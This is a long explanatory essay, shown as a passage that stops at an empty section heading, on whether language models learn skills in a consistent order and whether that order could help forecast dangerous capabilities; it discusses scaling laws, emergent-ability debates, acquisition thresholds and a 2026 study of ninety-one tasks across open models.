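# Whether language models acquire skills in a stable order, and whether that order can forecast dangerous capabilities

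## The question and the argument behind it

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. They gain abilities as training proceeds, and larger models have often had abilities that smaller ones lacked. Some of these are dangerous capabilities, which could enable severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI research that runs without human direction. Developers and governments would like to know about them in advance. The practical question is whether anyone can predict, from what a model can do today, which dangerous capability the next one will have.

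The order in which language models acquire skills might help forecast dangerous capabilities. If that order were always the same, we could use a model's present skills to find its place in the sequence and predict which skills it would acquire next. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support, finding that simple skills appear in a similar order in several groups of models. It is much less clear whether the idea extends to dangerous capabilities.

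In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Two years earlier, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives its cyber abilities as the main reason for withholding it from general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later put the model about seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw), but found it unclear how much better it was at finding flaws. So a forecaster in 2025 would have needed to predict both the timing of the jump and which of these two related abilities would make it.

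Some developers now have to attempt such forecasts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies with the most advanced models, requires signatories to define tiers of severe risk and estimate, for each risk, when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. Testing each new model directly cannot fully replace these forecasts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that careful studies of how much a model helps people do harm can take months, while new models arrive far faster.

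### How developers train and test models

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, which are called parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

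In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer.

During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Researchers can test these checkpoints to find when the model acquired a skill. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations.

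Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is often the share of tasks that the model gets right. A skill is the ability to do one defined kind of task, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, while a capability is a broader ability that draws on many skills, such as writing software. Benchmarks vary widely in what they combine. Liu and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. To do well on it, a model needs fluency with numbers, planning over several steps and an understanding of the language. When a model's score stalls, researchers cannot tell from the score alone which of these is missing.

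### What scaling laws forecast

Pretraining comes with its own measure of success, the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. On a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was a quarter, the loss is 1.39. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model has not trained on. The average falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that a formula, known as a scaling law, describes it well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form in widest use:

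L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large both became, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. If α is 0.3, each doubling of the model's size shrinks the term a/N^α by 19 percent. A developer can therefore fit the law to small training runs and predict the loss of a much larger one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes this use, but notes that performance on particular tasks is harder to predict and would be far more useful to know.

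The difficulty comes from averaging the loss over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on being able to multiply two-digit numbers, and that between two checkpoints the model's probability for the right token in those cases rises from 10 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.000022. Slightly better prediction of commas could produce the same fall, and a loss forecast correct to three decimal places would be consistent with either improvement.

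*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) called this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities paradoxical. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) likened investment in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the developer can be confident of getting valuable new capabilities but can say little about what they will be. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) described the resulting safety concern that if nobody can predict the abilities of larger models, those models could acquire dangerous ones without warning.

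*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the training data as defining a curve of capabilities, the loss as determining a point on that curve, and the scaling law as giving the resources needed to reach that point. On this view, the order of skills is a property of the curve and is not part of the formula for the loss.

Researchers usually forecast skills in two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes. They first predict the loss from training compute, then predict the benchmark score from the loss. The second prediction uses an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the loss is high, rises steeply around some particular loss, and flattens again near the top. To locate the steep part, researchers need some models whose scores have begun to rise. If every existing model scores near zero, the data fit any curve that rises beyond the range of models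 trained so far, so the rise could come with next year's model or never. Forecasters face this problem with dangerous capabilities that no model yet has. A common order of skills would help because forecasters could then draw on models' record with other skills.

### Measuring whether two orders agree

The acquisition time of a skill is the first checkpoint at which a model passes a set score on it, and the acquisition order is the ranking of skills by acquisition time. When researchers have finished models of different sizes but not their training checkpoints, they can rank skills by the smallest model that has each one. The table gives invented acquisition times for five skills in two models, in billions of training tokens.

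| Skill | Time in model A | Time in model B | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 10 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Putting a word in capitals | 40 | 150 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Forming a plural | 60 | 120 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Translating a word into French | 200 | 500 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 700 | 1,900 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the last column into one number. With n skills, no ties, and squared differences that add up to S, it is

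ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

Here S is 2 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and a value near 0 means one order is of little use in predicting the other.

Model B needs two to four times as much text as model A to acquire each skill, but this doesn't affect ρ, which compares only places in the ranking. A bigger problem for forecasting is that ρ gives a swap of neighbouring skills the same weight wherever it occurs. If the two models had instead disagreed about the order of translation and multiplication, ρ would still be 0.9, but a forecaster who had watched model A and knew that model B had its first three skills would have predicted the wrong skill next. With a hundred skills, ρ would be 0.99999 if only the last two were swapped.

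### The forecasting argument

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on how models' abilities form during training, states the hope plainly. If researchers could identify the loss at which a class of capabilities such as strategic planning tends to appear, developers could anticipate it during a training run and have their tests ready. Liu and colleagues propose something similar, a set of simple tasks that would show whether a model in training is ahead of schedule or behind it. To get from there to a forecast of dangerous capabilities takes five premises. (A model family, in the second of them, is a group of models that share a general design, usually in several sizes.)

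1. Researchers can fix the moment at which a model acquires a skill without arbitrary choices.
2. The resulting order repeats across training runs, model families and sizes.
3. Researchers can write the order as positions on one scale or a few.
4. They can estimate in advance the position of a task that no model can yet do, and the growth of models' ability.
5. Dangerous capabilities sit on the scale as other capabilities do.

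If all five premises hold, a forecaster can use a current model's place on the scale to predict which dangerous capability comes next and roughly when. Each premise has to be true in a fairly strong sense.

Accuracy may climb over many checkpoints, so the moment of acquisition depends on which score researchers count as a pass, how they word the test and how many attempts they allow. These choices don't undermine the argument as long as reasonable ones lead to the same order. If capitals come before plurals at a pass mark of 50 percent but after them at 80 percent, the order depends partly on the pass mark.

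The order has to repeat in models that do not exist yet. Ten past models may agree with one another, but the forecast concerns an eleventh, which may be larger, learn from different data and go through more post-training. The argument also conflates two sequences that could differ. Checkpoints from one run show the order in which a single model learns skills, whereas a forecast about the next model concerns the order in which successive finished models gain them. Finally, the agreement has to hold among the hardest skills, where new capabilities appear, and a high correlation over the whole list of skills does not guarantee that it will.

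A scale is more useful for forecasting than an order alone because it shows how far apart tasks are. Two tasks that are neighbours in the order may arrive a month apart or ten years apart. A scale gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability in the same units. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing, is one way to estimate both. With a single scale, the next task is the easiest one that the model cannot yet do. If there are two scales, say one for programming and one for biology, forecasters also need to know how fast each ability is growing to tell which task comes next. A few scales are manageable, but if every task needed its own, forecasters would again have to extrapolate each task separately.

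Estimating where an unsolved task falls in the order is probably the step most open to error. When every model fails a task, the failures show that it is too hard for all of them, but not by how much. The estimate has to come from other information, perhaps the time a human expert needs for the task or the difficulty of its component steps. Growth in ability needs a separate forecast, per unit of compute or per year, and that forecast has to stay accurate when developers change how they train their models.

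A developer could delay one dangerous capability relative to the rest by removing virology papers from the training data, or advance one by training a model intensively on software flaws. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cautions that the benchmarks that warn of biological risk may not be the ones that foreshadow a jump in cyber skill. Danger also depends on how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it, so a model's position on a scale of test tasks indicates danger only to the extent that test scores track that difference.

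### Three forecasts of rising difficulty

The easiest forecast to make is that models will improve, and it needs none of the five premises. A scaling law for the loss and continued growth in compute are enough to predict a lower loss, which tends to accompany better average performance across many practical tasks. But a safety team can't use this forecast to decide what to prepare for.

Predicting when a specific capability will arrive, such as carrying out an attack on a company's network from start to finish, is harder. The European Commission's code calls for similar forecasts. If models already succeed some of the time, a forecaster can extrapolate from their record on that capability without using the order of skills. If they always fail, the forecaster needs a scale and an estimate of where the capability falls on it, and both depend on assumptions.

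Predicting which of several capabilities will arrive first is usually even harder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a single scale fits, that the best model is at 100, and that ability is known to grow by 10 points a year. A cyber task has an estimated difficulty of 120 and a biology task 125, each with an independent standard error of 10 points. The cyber task is then about two years away, give or take a year, which is precise enough for planning. But the gap between the tasks is 5 points, with a standard error of about 14, so the chance that the cyber task is really the easier one is only about 64 percent.

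When two capabilities depend on a single scale of ability and their estimated difficulties are far apart, their order is easier to forecast than their dates, because a mistake about the growth rate shifts both dates without changing their order. This advantage disappears when they depend on different scales, because the forecaster can be wrong about each growth rate separately. Predicting which dangerous capability the next model will have means predicting order, and the usual candidates (cyberattack, biological weapons, autonomous AI research) draw on quite different knowledge, so they may not share a scale.

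## What counts as acquiring a skill

To rank skills by when a model acquires them, researchers need a date for each one. Let A(s) be the share of test questions on a skill that the model answers correctly at checkpoint s, and let c be the pass mark. The acquisition time is

T = min { s : A(s) ≥ c }

which is the first checkpoint at which the model reaches the pass mark. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same definition. The formula leaves the researcher to choose the pass mark, the rule for scoring answers and the way of prompting the model. Changing any of these can reverse the order of two skills in a model that has not itself changed.

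Because T records the first pass, a lucky score can also set it too early. Three of the logic tasks that Liu and colleagues use have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 10 right, enough to clear an 80 percent pass mark. Over 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one such fluke would be about a third if the model guessed independently each time. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter definition that makes these flukes very unlikely, because the model has to stay above the pass mark for three checkpoints in a row.

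### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 80 percent, that counts as having the skill in every model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's own best score. Relative thresholds are somewhat appealing when a test contains faulty questions, since no model will then get close to 100 percent. But they can credit a model with a skill it lacks and distort the order in which skills seem to appear. If a weak model peaks at 20 percent on two-digit multiplication, half of its best score is 10 percent, which shows no competence. If the same model peaks at 98 percent on copying words, it needs 49 percent to pass that test, so it could appear to learn multiplication first.

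Relative thresholds are also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody knows a model's best score until training ends, and a longer run can change the dates researchers have already assigned to skills. Liu and colleagues found that the order of skills varied much more between models under relative thresholds than under absolute ones.

An absolute threshold gives "acquired" the same meaning in every model, but the order of acquisition can still depend on where researchers set the threshold, as in the earlier example of capital letters and plurals. The order reverses when one skill reaches a lower threshold first but then improves so slowly that the other skill reaches a higher threshold before it does.

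With an absolute threshold, the order in which a model acquires skills also partly reflects how difficult each test is. Liu and colleagues test knowledge of capital cities on 184 countries, so a model needs about 148 of them to pass at 80 percent. If the test covered only the 50 largest countries, the model would probably pass earlier, perhaps before acquiring a skill that now comes first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the threshold marks roughly when the computation behind a skill starts to work. This is plausible for copying, since a model that can copy one random string can probably copy most of them. It is less plausible for capitals, because a model can learn them one at a time, and when it passes depends heavily on how obscure the listed countries are.

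A forecaster can still use an order of difficulty if it holds in the next model. But models that share this order don't necessarily share a learning process, because they could learn in quite different ways and still do poorly on the same tests.

A fixed score is also easier to reach by guessing on some tests than on others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) corrects for this by requiring (p − g)/(1 − g) to exceed 0.6, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer and g is the probability expected from guessing. The model must therefore give the right answer a probability above 60 percent on an open question, 70 percent on a question with four options and 80 percent on a true-or-false statement.

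### How the scoring rule changes the date

Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its accuracy on an answer of L tokens is p^L.

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on one-token answers | Accuracy on five-token answers | Average tokens right out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
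| 30% | 30% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3.5 |
| 87% | 87% | 50% | 4.35 |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 4.75 |

With a pass mark of 50 percent, the model acquires the one-token task when p reaches 0.5 and the five-token task only when p reaches about 0.87. The longer task seems to come later, although the model's underlying progress on both is identical. If researchers instead scored the share of correct tokens (the last column), the model would pass both tasks at the same value of p.

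When a list mixes short and long answers, requiring an exact match can make the skills with longer answers appear later. Liu and colleagues require an exact match on all 91 of their tasks, whose answers range from a single letter to whole words spelled backwards, so some of the difference in dates may come from the length of the answers. Tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a company's network, have the same problem. If 20 independent steps must all succeed, a model needs about 97 percent reliability on each to succeed half the time.

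### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scoring became central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears can change. Better training data, for example, could lower it.

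"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also notes that exact matching can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But the paper calls scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because they also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label instead of writing a long answer.

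The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong tokens, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They then added more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were slightly better than chance. A short test can easily miss this, because a model with an accuracy of 0.2 percent will get nothing right on most tests of 100 questions.

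Schaeffer and colleagues also offered an explanation for sudden jumps on multiple-choice tasks. A model gets no credit for a question until it gives the correct option the highest probability, so its score can jump while that probability rises gradually. When they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

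Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematical model implies that answer length can greatly affect the order in which language models acquire skills. Suppose the loss per token falls with model size N as (k/N)^a, where k and a are constants. Accuracy on an L-token answer is then exp(−L(k/N)^a), and the model size needed to reach any pass mark is proportional to L^(1/a). If a is 0.3, a five-token answer requires a model about 210 times as large as a one-token answer. This calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true in practice, so the figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate.

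Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two large multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct option. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token. In its experiments, intervening on a few attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, brought out capabilities before the models would have shown them unaided.

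Chance also affects whether a model acquires a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size that differed only in their random starting conditions and the order of their training data were trained on addition, then tested on longer sums. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one good at the longer sums and one poor. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth improvement or a jump, depending on which runs happened to succeed.

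A loss curve can also look smooth when the model is changing suddenly, because many small jumps at different times add up to a gradual decline. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and followed its loss on 5,000 answer digits. When they grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups largely matched positions in the answer, but none isolated the digits that depend on carrying a one. They then split each digit's loss into contributions from different directions of change in the model's parameters. This produced a group in which 97 percent of the digits involved a carry, compared with about half in the best earlier group. Along some directions, the loss fell suddenly after the overall curve had flattened.

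A similar analysis of a model trained on Wikipedia found grammatical constructions. The two models had only 9 million and 40 million parameters. A sudden drop in loss along one direction also doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy on the skill jumps.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that by November 2026 it was clear that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It was still an open question which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. A genuine jump makes a skill easy to date. If the probability of a correct answer goes from 5 to 95 percent between neighbouring checkpoints, every reasonable pass mark gives the same date. Skills that improve gradually are harder to date because the result depends on the pass mark.

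### Having a skill and showing it

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the test did not bring the skill out. Results that Wei and colleagues collected show how much this difference can matter. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers. When researchers instead fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to write out the intermediate steps, this method began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. The fine-tuning may also have taught these models to add, so bringing out an existing skill may explain only part of the gap.

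Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles benchmark tasks, which is legitimate but makes models harder to compare. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines this problem in 56 models. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Both differences nearly disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-related examples.

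Much of the MMLU gap came from the format. When the researchers left out the list of options and took the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, newer models had no significant advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the researchers produced a gap of 11 or 12 points just by rewriting the questions as multiple choice. So newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

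Training on the test task also changed how much compute models seemed to need to acquire the skill. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10^22 operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20, roughly a twentieth as much. Practice with the format had shifted a jump that remained when performance was measured with the Brier score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them. This works best when the examples teach little beyond the format, but the roughly 600,000 mathematics examples they used for GSM8K could well have taught some mathematics.

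The results of Elhelo and colleagues count against the idea that each model has a fixed stock of skills that the right prompt merely reveals. They tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a format as acquired at the checkpoint where the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. The model reached that threshold at 70,000 training steps for completing a sentence, 99,000 for multiple choice, and 868,000 for picking out the wrong answer. For judging statements true or false, it reached the threshold only in a later stage of pretraining.

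Some of this delay comes from learning the formats, so Elhelo and colleagues looked at cases in which the model already knew a fact in one format and could handle a second format. In 48 percent of these cases, it still could not retrieve the fact there. In other models, they found small sets of components that mattered mainly for one fact in one format. At least for facts like these, "knows the capital of France" is too loose a description of a skill to date its acquisition to a single point in training.

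### What a usable definition must specify

Taken literally, the first premise of the forecasting argument is false, because no acquisition time is free of choices that another careful researcher might make differently. A weaker version could still support a forecast. Researchers would fix the choices in advance, apply them to every model and check whether reasonable alternatives give the same order. Their definition would need to cover:

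- the test questions, including how many there are, how hard they are and how long the answers are;
- the scoring rule, including any credit for partly correct answers and any correction for guessing;
- the pass mark, and how many checkpoints in a row the model must stay above it;
- the prompt, the number of attempts, any tools the model may use and any fine-tuning before the test;
- the spacing of the checkpoints, and the treatment of ties and of skills that the model never acquires.

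The pass mark should follow from an account of what having the skill means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every test score rests on such an account, usually an unstated one. In one account they describe, a model either has a skill or lacks it. A model with the skill still gets some fraction of questions wrong by mistake, and a model without it guesses some fraction correctly. A sensible pass mark then lies between the scores expected from these two models. Jo and Wilson also point out that wording, settings and context can shift scores systematically. Adding more questions worded in the same style won't average out a shift caused by wording, so the definition should require several wordings.

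*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of sudden emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the scoring, the subset of questions and the prompt, and if there is evidence of a mechanism behind it. Researchers could apply the same checks to an acquisition order and treat two skills as tied if a reasonable change to the scoring, questions or prompt reverses their order. For dangerous capabilities, they should also match the prompting and fine-tuning that a determined user could do, because a casual prompt may not elicit the capability until well after the model has become dangerous.

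## The order in which skills appear during training

Researchers first looked for a common order in grammar. *Probing Across Time* (2021) found that RoBERTa, an early language model, learned grammar and facts at different rates during training. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models with different designs learned grammatical constructions in a similar order. But forecasting requires an order that extends beyond grammar to skills as different as translation and arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues looked for one in 2026. Their study is the most direct evidence for the second premise of the forecasting argument, that the order repeats from one model to another.

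### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu and colleagues used nine open models whose developers had published checkpoints. Three were OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and one was an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion. Three more were from Pythia, an older family, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The other two were Amber and Crystal, from the LLM360 project, with 7 billion parameters each. LLM360 trained Amber mostly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

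That makes nine models, matching the paper's text. The main results table includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, and so compares 45 pairs of models, while the appendix compares the 36 pairs possible with nine. The appendix uses between 93 and 107 tasks per pair, although the paper lists only 91. These mismatches don't change the overall pattern, but they make the exact figures a little uncertain.

The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training (Pythia's training ends at 300 billion). Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple. They include copying a string of letters, putting a word in capitals, forming plurals, translating single words, naming capital cities, answering questions about a short passage and doing arithmetic. Some come from a set of psychological tests published in 1976. The other 38 are composites, which chain simple operations.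 In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", and in another it must translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards.

Copying came first, and simple coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) also came early in every model. Switching between capital and small letters came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, and then by tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last, if the model learned them at all.

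With a pass mark of 80 percent, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. The next table shows how much the correlation depends on how acquisition is defined. The first row covers ten models, and the other rows cover nine.

| When a model counts as having the skill | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score above 80 percent | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
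| First score above 50 percent | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Above 80 percent at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80 percent of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The three absolute definitions give similar averages, which is reassuring because a forecaster has no strong reason to prefer one of them. Under relative thresholds, however, the agreement between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 1.4B is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

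Model size seems to affect how closely two models agree on the order of skills more than training data does. Amber and Crystal correlate at 0.87 despite their different data mixtures. OLMo-2 1B correlates at 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which is from another family, but at only 0.72 with OLMo-2 13B. The lowest correlation in the main table is between the smallest model and the largest.

### What a correlation of 0.81 means for a forecast

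All 45 correlations are far too high to be due to chance, so the orders are related. But a forecaster also needs to know how often one model's order correctly predicts another's.

Suppose that each skill has a position in model A and a position in model B, and that across skills the two positions follow a bivariate normal distribution, the standard bell-shaped model for a pair of correlated quantities. Spearman's ρ then converts into an ordinary correlation r, and r into the probability P that two skills picked at random come in the same order in both models:

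r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A ρ of 0.81 gives an r of 0.82 and a P of 0.81, so about four in five pairs of skills keep their order, compared with half by chance. The share is 73 percent for the least similar pair of models in the main table and 89 percent for the most similar. Under relative thresholds, it is about two in three.

Many randomly chosen pairs are easy, because the two skills are far apart. Nobody needs a study to predict that a model will copy letters before it solves multistep arithmetic problems. Under the same assumption, if two skills are d standard deviations apart in model A, the chance that model B learns them in the same order is

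Φ( rd / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies this to pairs around the middle of a list of 91 skills.

| Places apart in model A | Chance that model B has the same order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 40 | 88% |

Model A's order is hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which of two neighbouring skills a model will learn first. The next skill a model learns nearly always has several neighbours that the model could learn instead. A forecaster has to place it correctly against all of them to name it, so the chance of success is even lower. The order is much more useful for coarser forecasts, such as predicting that a model with none of the translation skills is unlikely to be good at multistep arithmetic soon.

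The calculation may be too pessimistic for the hardest skills. A normal distribution spaces skills more widely at both ends, so the last two of the 91 would keep their order about 65 percent of the time. But that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution, and there is no reason to think real skills are spaced more widely at the hard end of a list that researchers happened to write.

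Forecasters could also improve their predictions by averaging the orders of many earlier models, which would remove some of each model's quirks. If the models differ only by independent noise around one shared order, knowing that order perfectly would raise the share of skill pairs ordered correctly from 81 to about 86 percent. For adjacent skills in the middle of the list, it would raise the share from 51 to 52 percent.

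### Tasks that no model learns, and tasks that all learn early

Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks that a model never learns as tied for last. If two models fail the same tasks, those tasks count as agreement, although nobody has observed their order.

Tasks that both models fail could raise the correlation between their orders considerably. Models usually scored zero throughout training on composites that require spelling a word backwards, which make up 12 of the 38 composites. Suppose that two models both fail those 12 and acquire the other 79 tasks in unrelated orders. The correlation over all 91 tasks would still be 0.34. To reach 0.81 overall, the two models would need a correlation of only 0.71 on the 79 tasks they learned, which means that about three in four pairs of tasks would keep their order instead of four in five. The real number of shared failures varies between pairs of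 models, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect.

The simplest skills can also be hard to put in order, because models learn them quickly relative to the gap between checkpoints. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites work on Pythia in which a variety of circuits (groups of components that together do a particular job, such as continuing a repeated pattern) formed after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. A model could easily learn several simple tasks before the first useful checkpoint, and they would all appear to have been learned at the same time.

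Ties are also common in the middle of the list, since 91 tasks share about 20 possible dates. A forecaster would want to know whether neighbouring skills that now look simultaneous appear in a consistent order or one that varies at random, and a study with checkpoints every billion tokens might show this.

The correlation of 0.81 may also understate the agreement between models. Luck on the shorter tests can shift the checkpoint at which a skill seems to appear by one or more, and random errors of this kind usually lower a correlation. Longer tests would show whether some of the disagreement comes from the tests, and they would be cheap to run.

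### Whether composite skills follow their parts

If a model must be able to do the parts of a task before it can do the whole, forecasters could reason about a capability that no model has yet by listing its parts and watching for the last one to appear. Liu and colleagues built their composite tasks to test this idea, because the parts of an artificial chain are known in advance.

The paper reports 76 cases but lists only 38 composites, and it does not explain the difference. In 54 cases (71 percent), the composite appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one part, which the paper calls a weak inversion, and in 3 it came before both. If a composite and its two parts arrived in random order, each outcome would occur a third of the time, so 71 percent is well above chance, and composites rarely precede both their parts.

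The 54 successes include ties. A composite counts as a success if it appears at the same checkpoint as one of its parts, or if the model never learns either the composite or the part. Many reversed-word tasks stay at zero throughout training, so some of the successes may involve no observed order.

Some of the failures probably come from the tests. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. In the paper's example, the simple task is to give the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites require the first letter of a single word, so the simple task may be harder than the step the composites need. The tests could also explain weak inversions. One composite task is to give the first letter of a word's French translation. English and French words often begin with the same letter, so a model could do fairly well on this task before it can pass the translation test,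 which requires the whole French word.

These explanations are consistent with the idea that models learn the parts of a task before the whole, but they make that idea harder to use for forecasting. Even for these artificial tasks, the researchers' list of parts did not always match what a model needed to pass. Someone breaking down an attack on a company's network would be far less certain which parts are necessary, and a model that lacked one of them might find a way to succeed without it.

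### Predicting learning curves from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would learn a composite without testing it on that composite during training. They used the model's internal state, a list of numbers that the network computes just before it begins its answer. For each task, they averaged these numbers over the prompts the model answered correctly to get a single vector. They then set aside one composite and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to the composite's.

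The predicted curves matched the real ones fairly well. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. OLMo-2 7B's predicted curve had an R² of 0.99 for translating a French word into English and capitalising it, but only 0.51 when the translation went from English to French.

The method worked less well when the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone. The average error rose in all nine models, from about 11 points to 24, although R² fell in only seven. The two measures can disagree because R² here is a squared correlation, which depends on the shape of the curve but not its height. A prediction that is 20 points too low at every checkpoint could still have an R² of 1. So the simple tasks gave a reasonable idea of the shape of a composite's curve but a poor idea of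 how good the model would get, which a safety team would care about at least as much.

The method has two further limits as a way to forecast new capabilities. It predicts a task's accuracy at a given checkpoint from the other tasks' scores at that same checkpoint, so it fills in a missing curve and does not predict later scores. It also needs correct answers from models to compute a task's vector, so it cannot compute one for a task that every model fails.

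### Repeated runs and other designs

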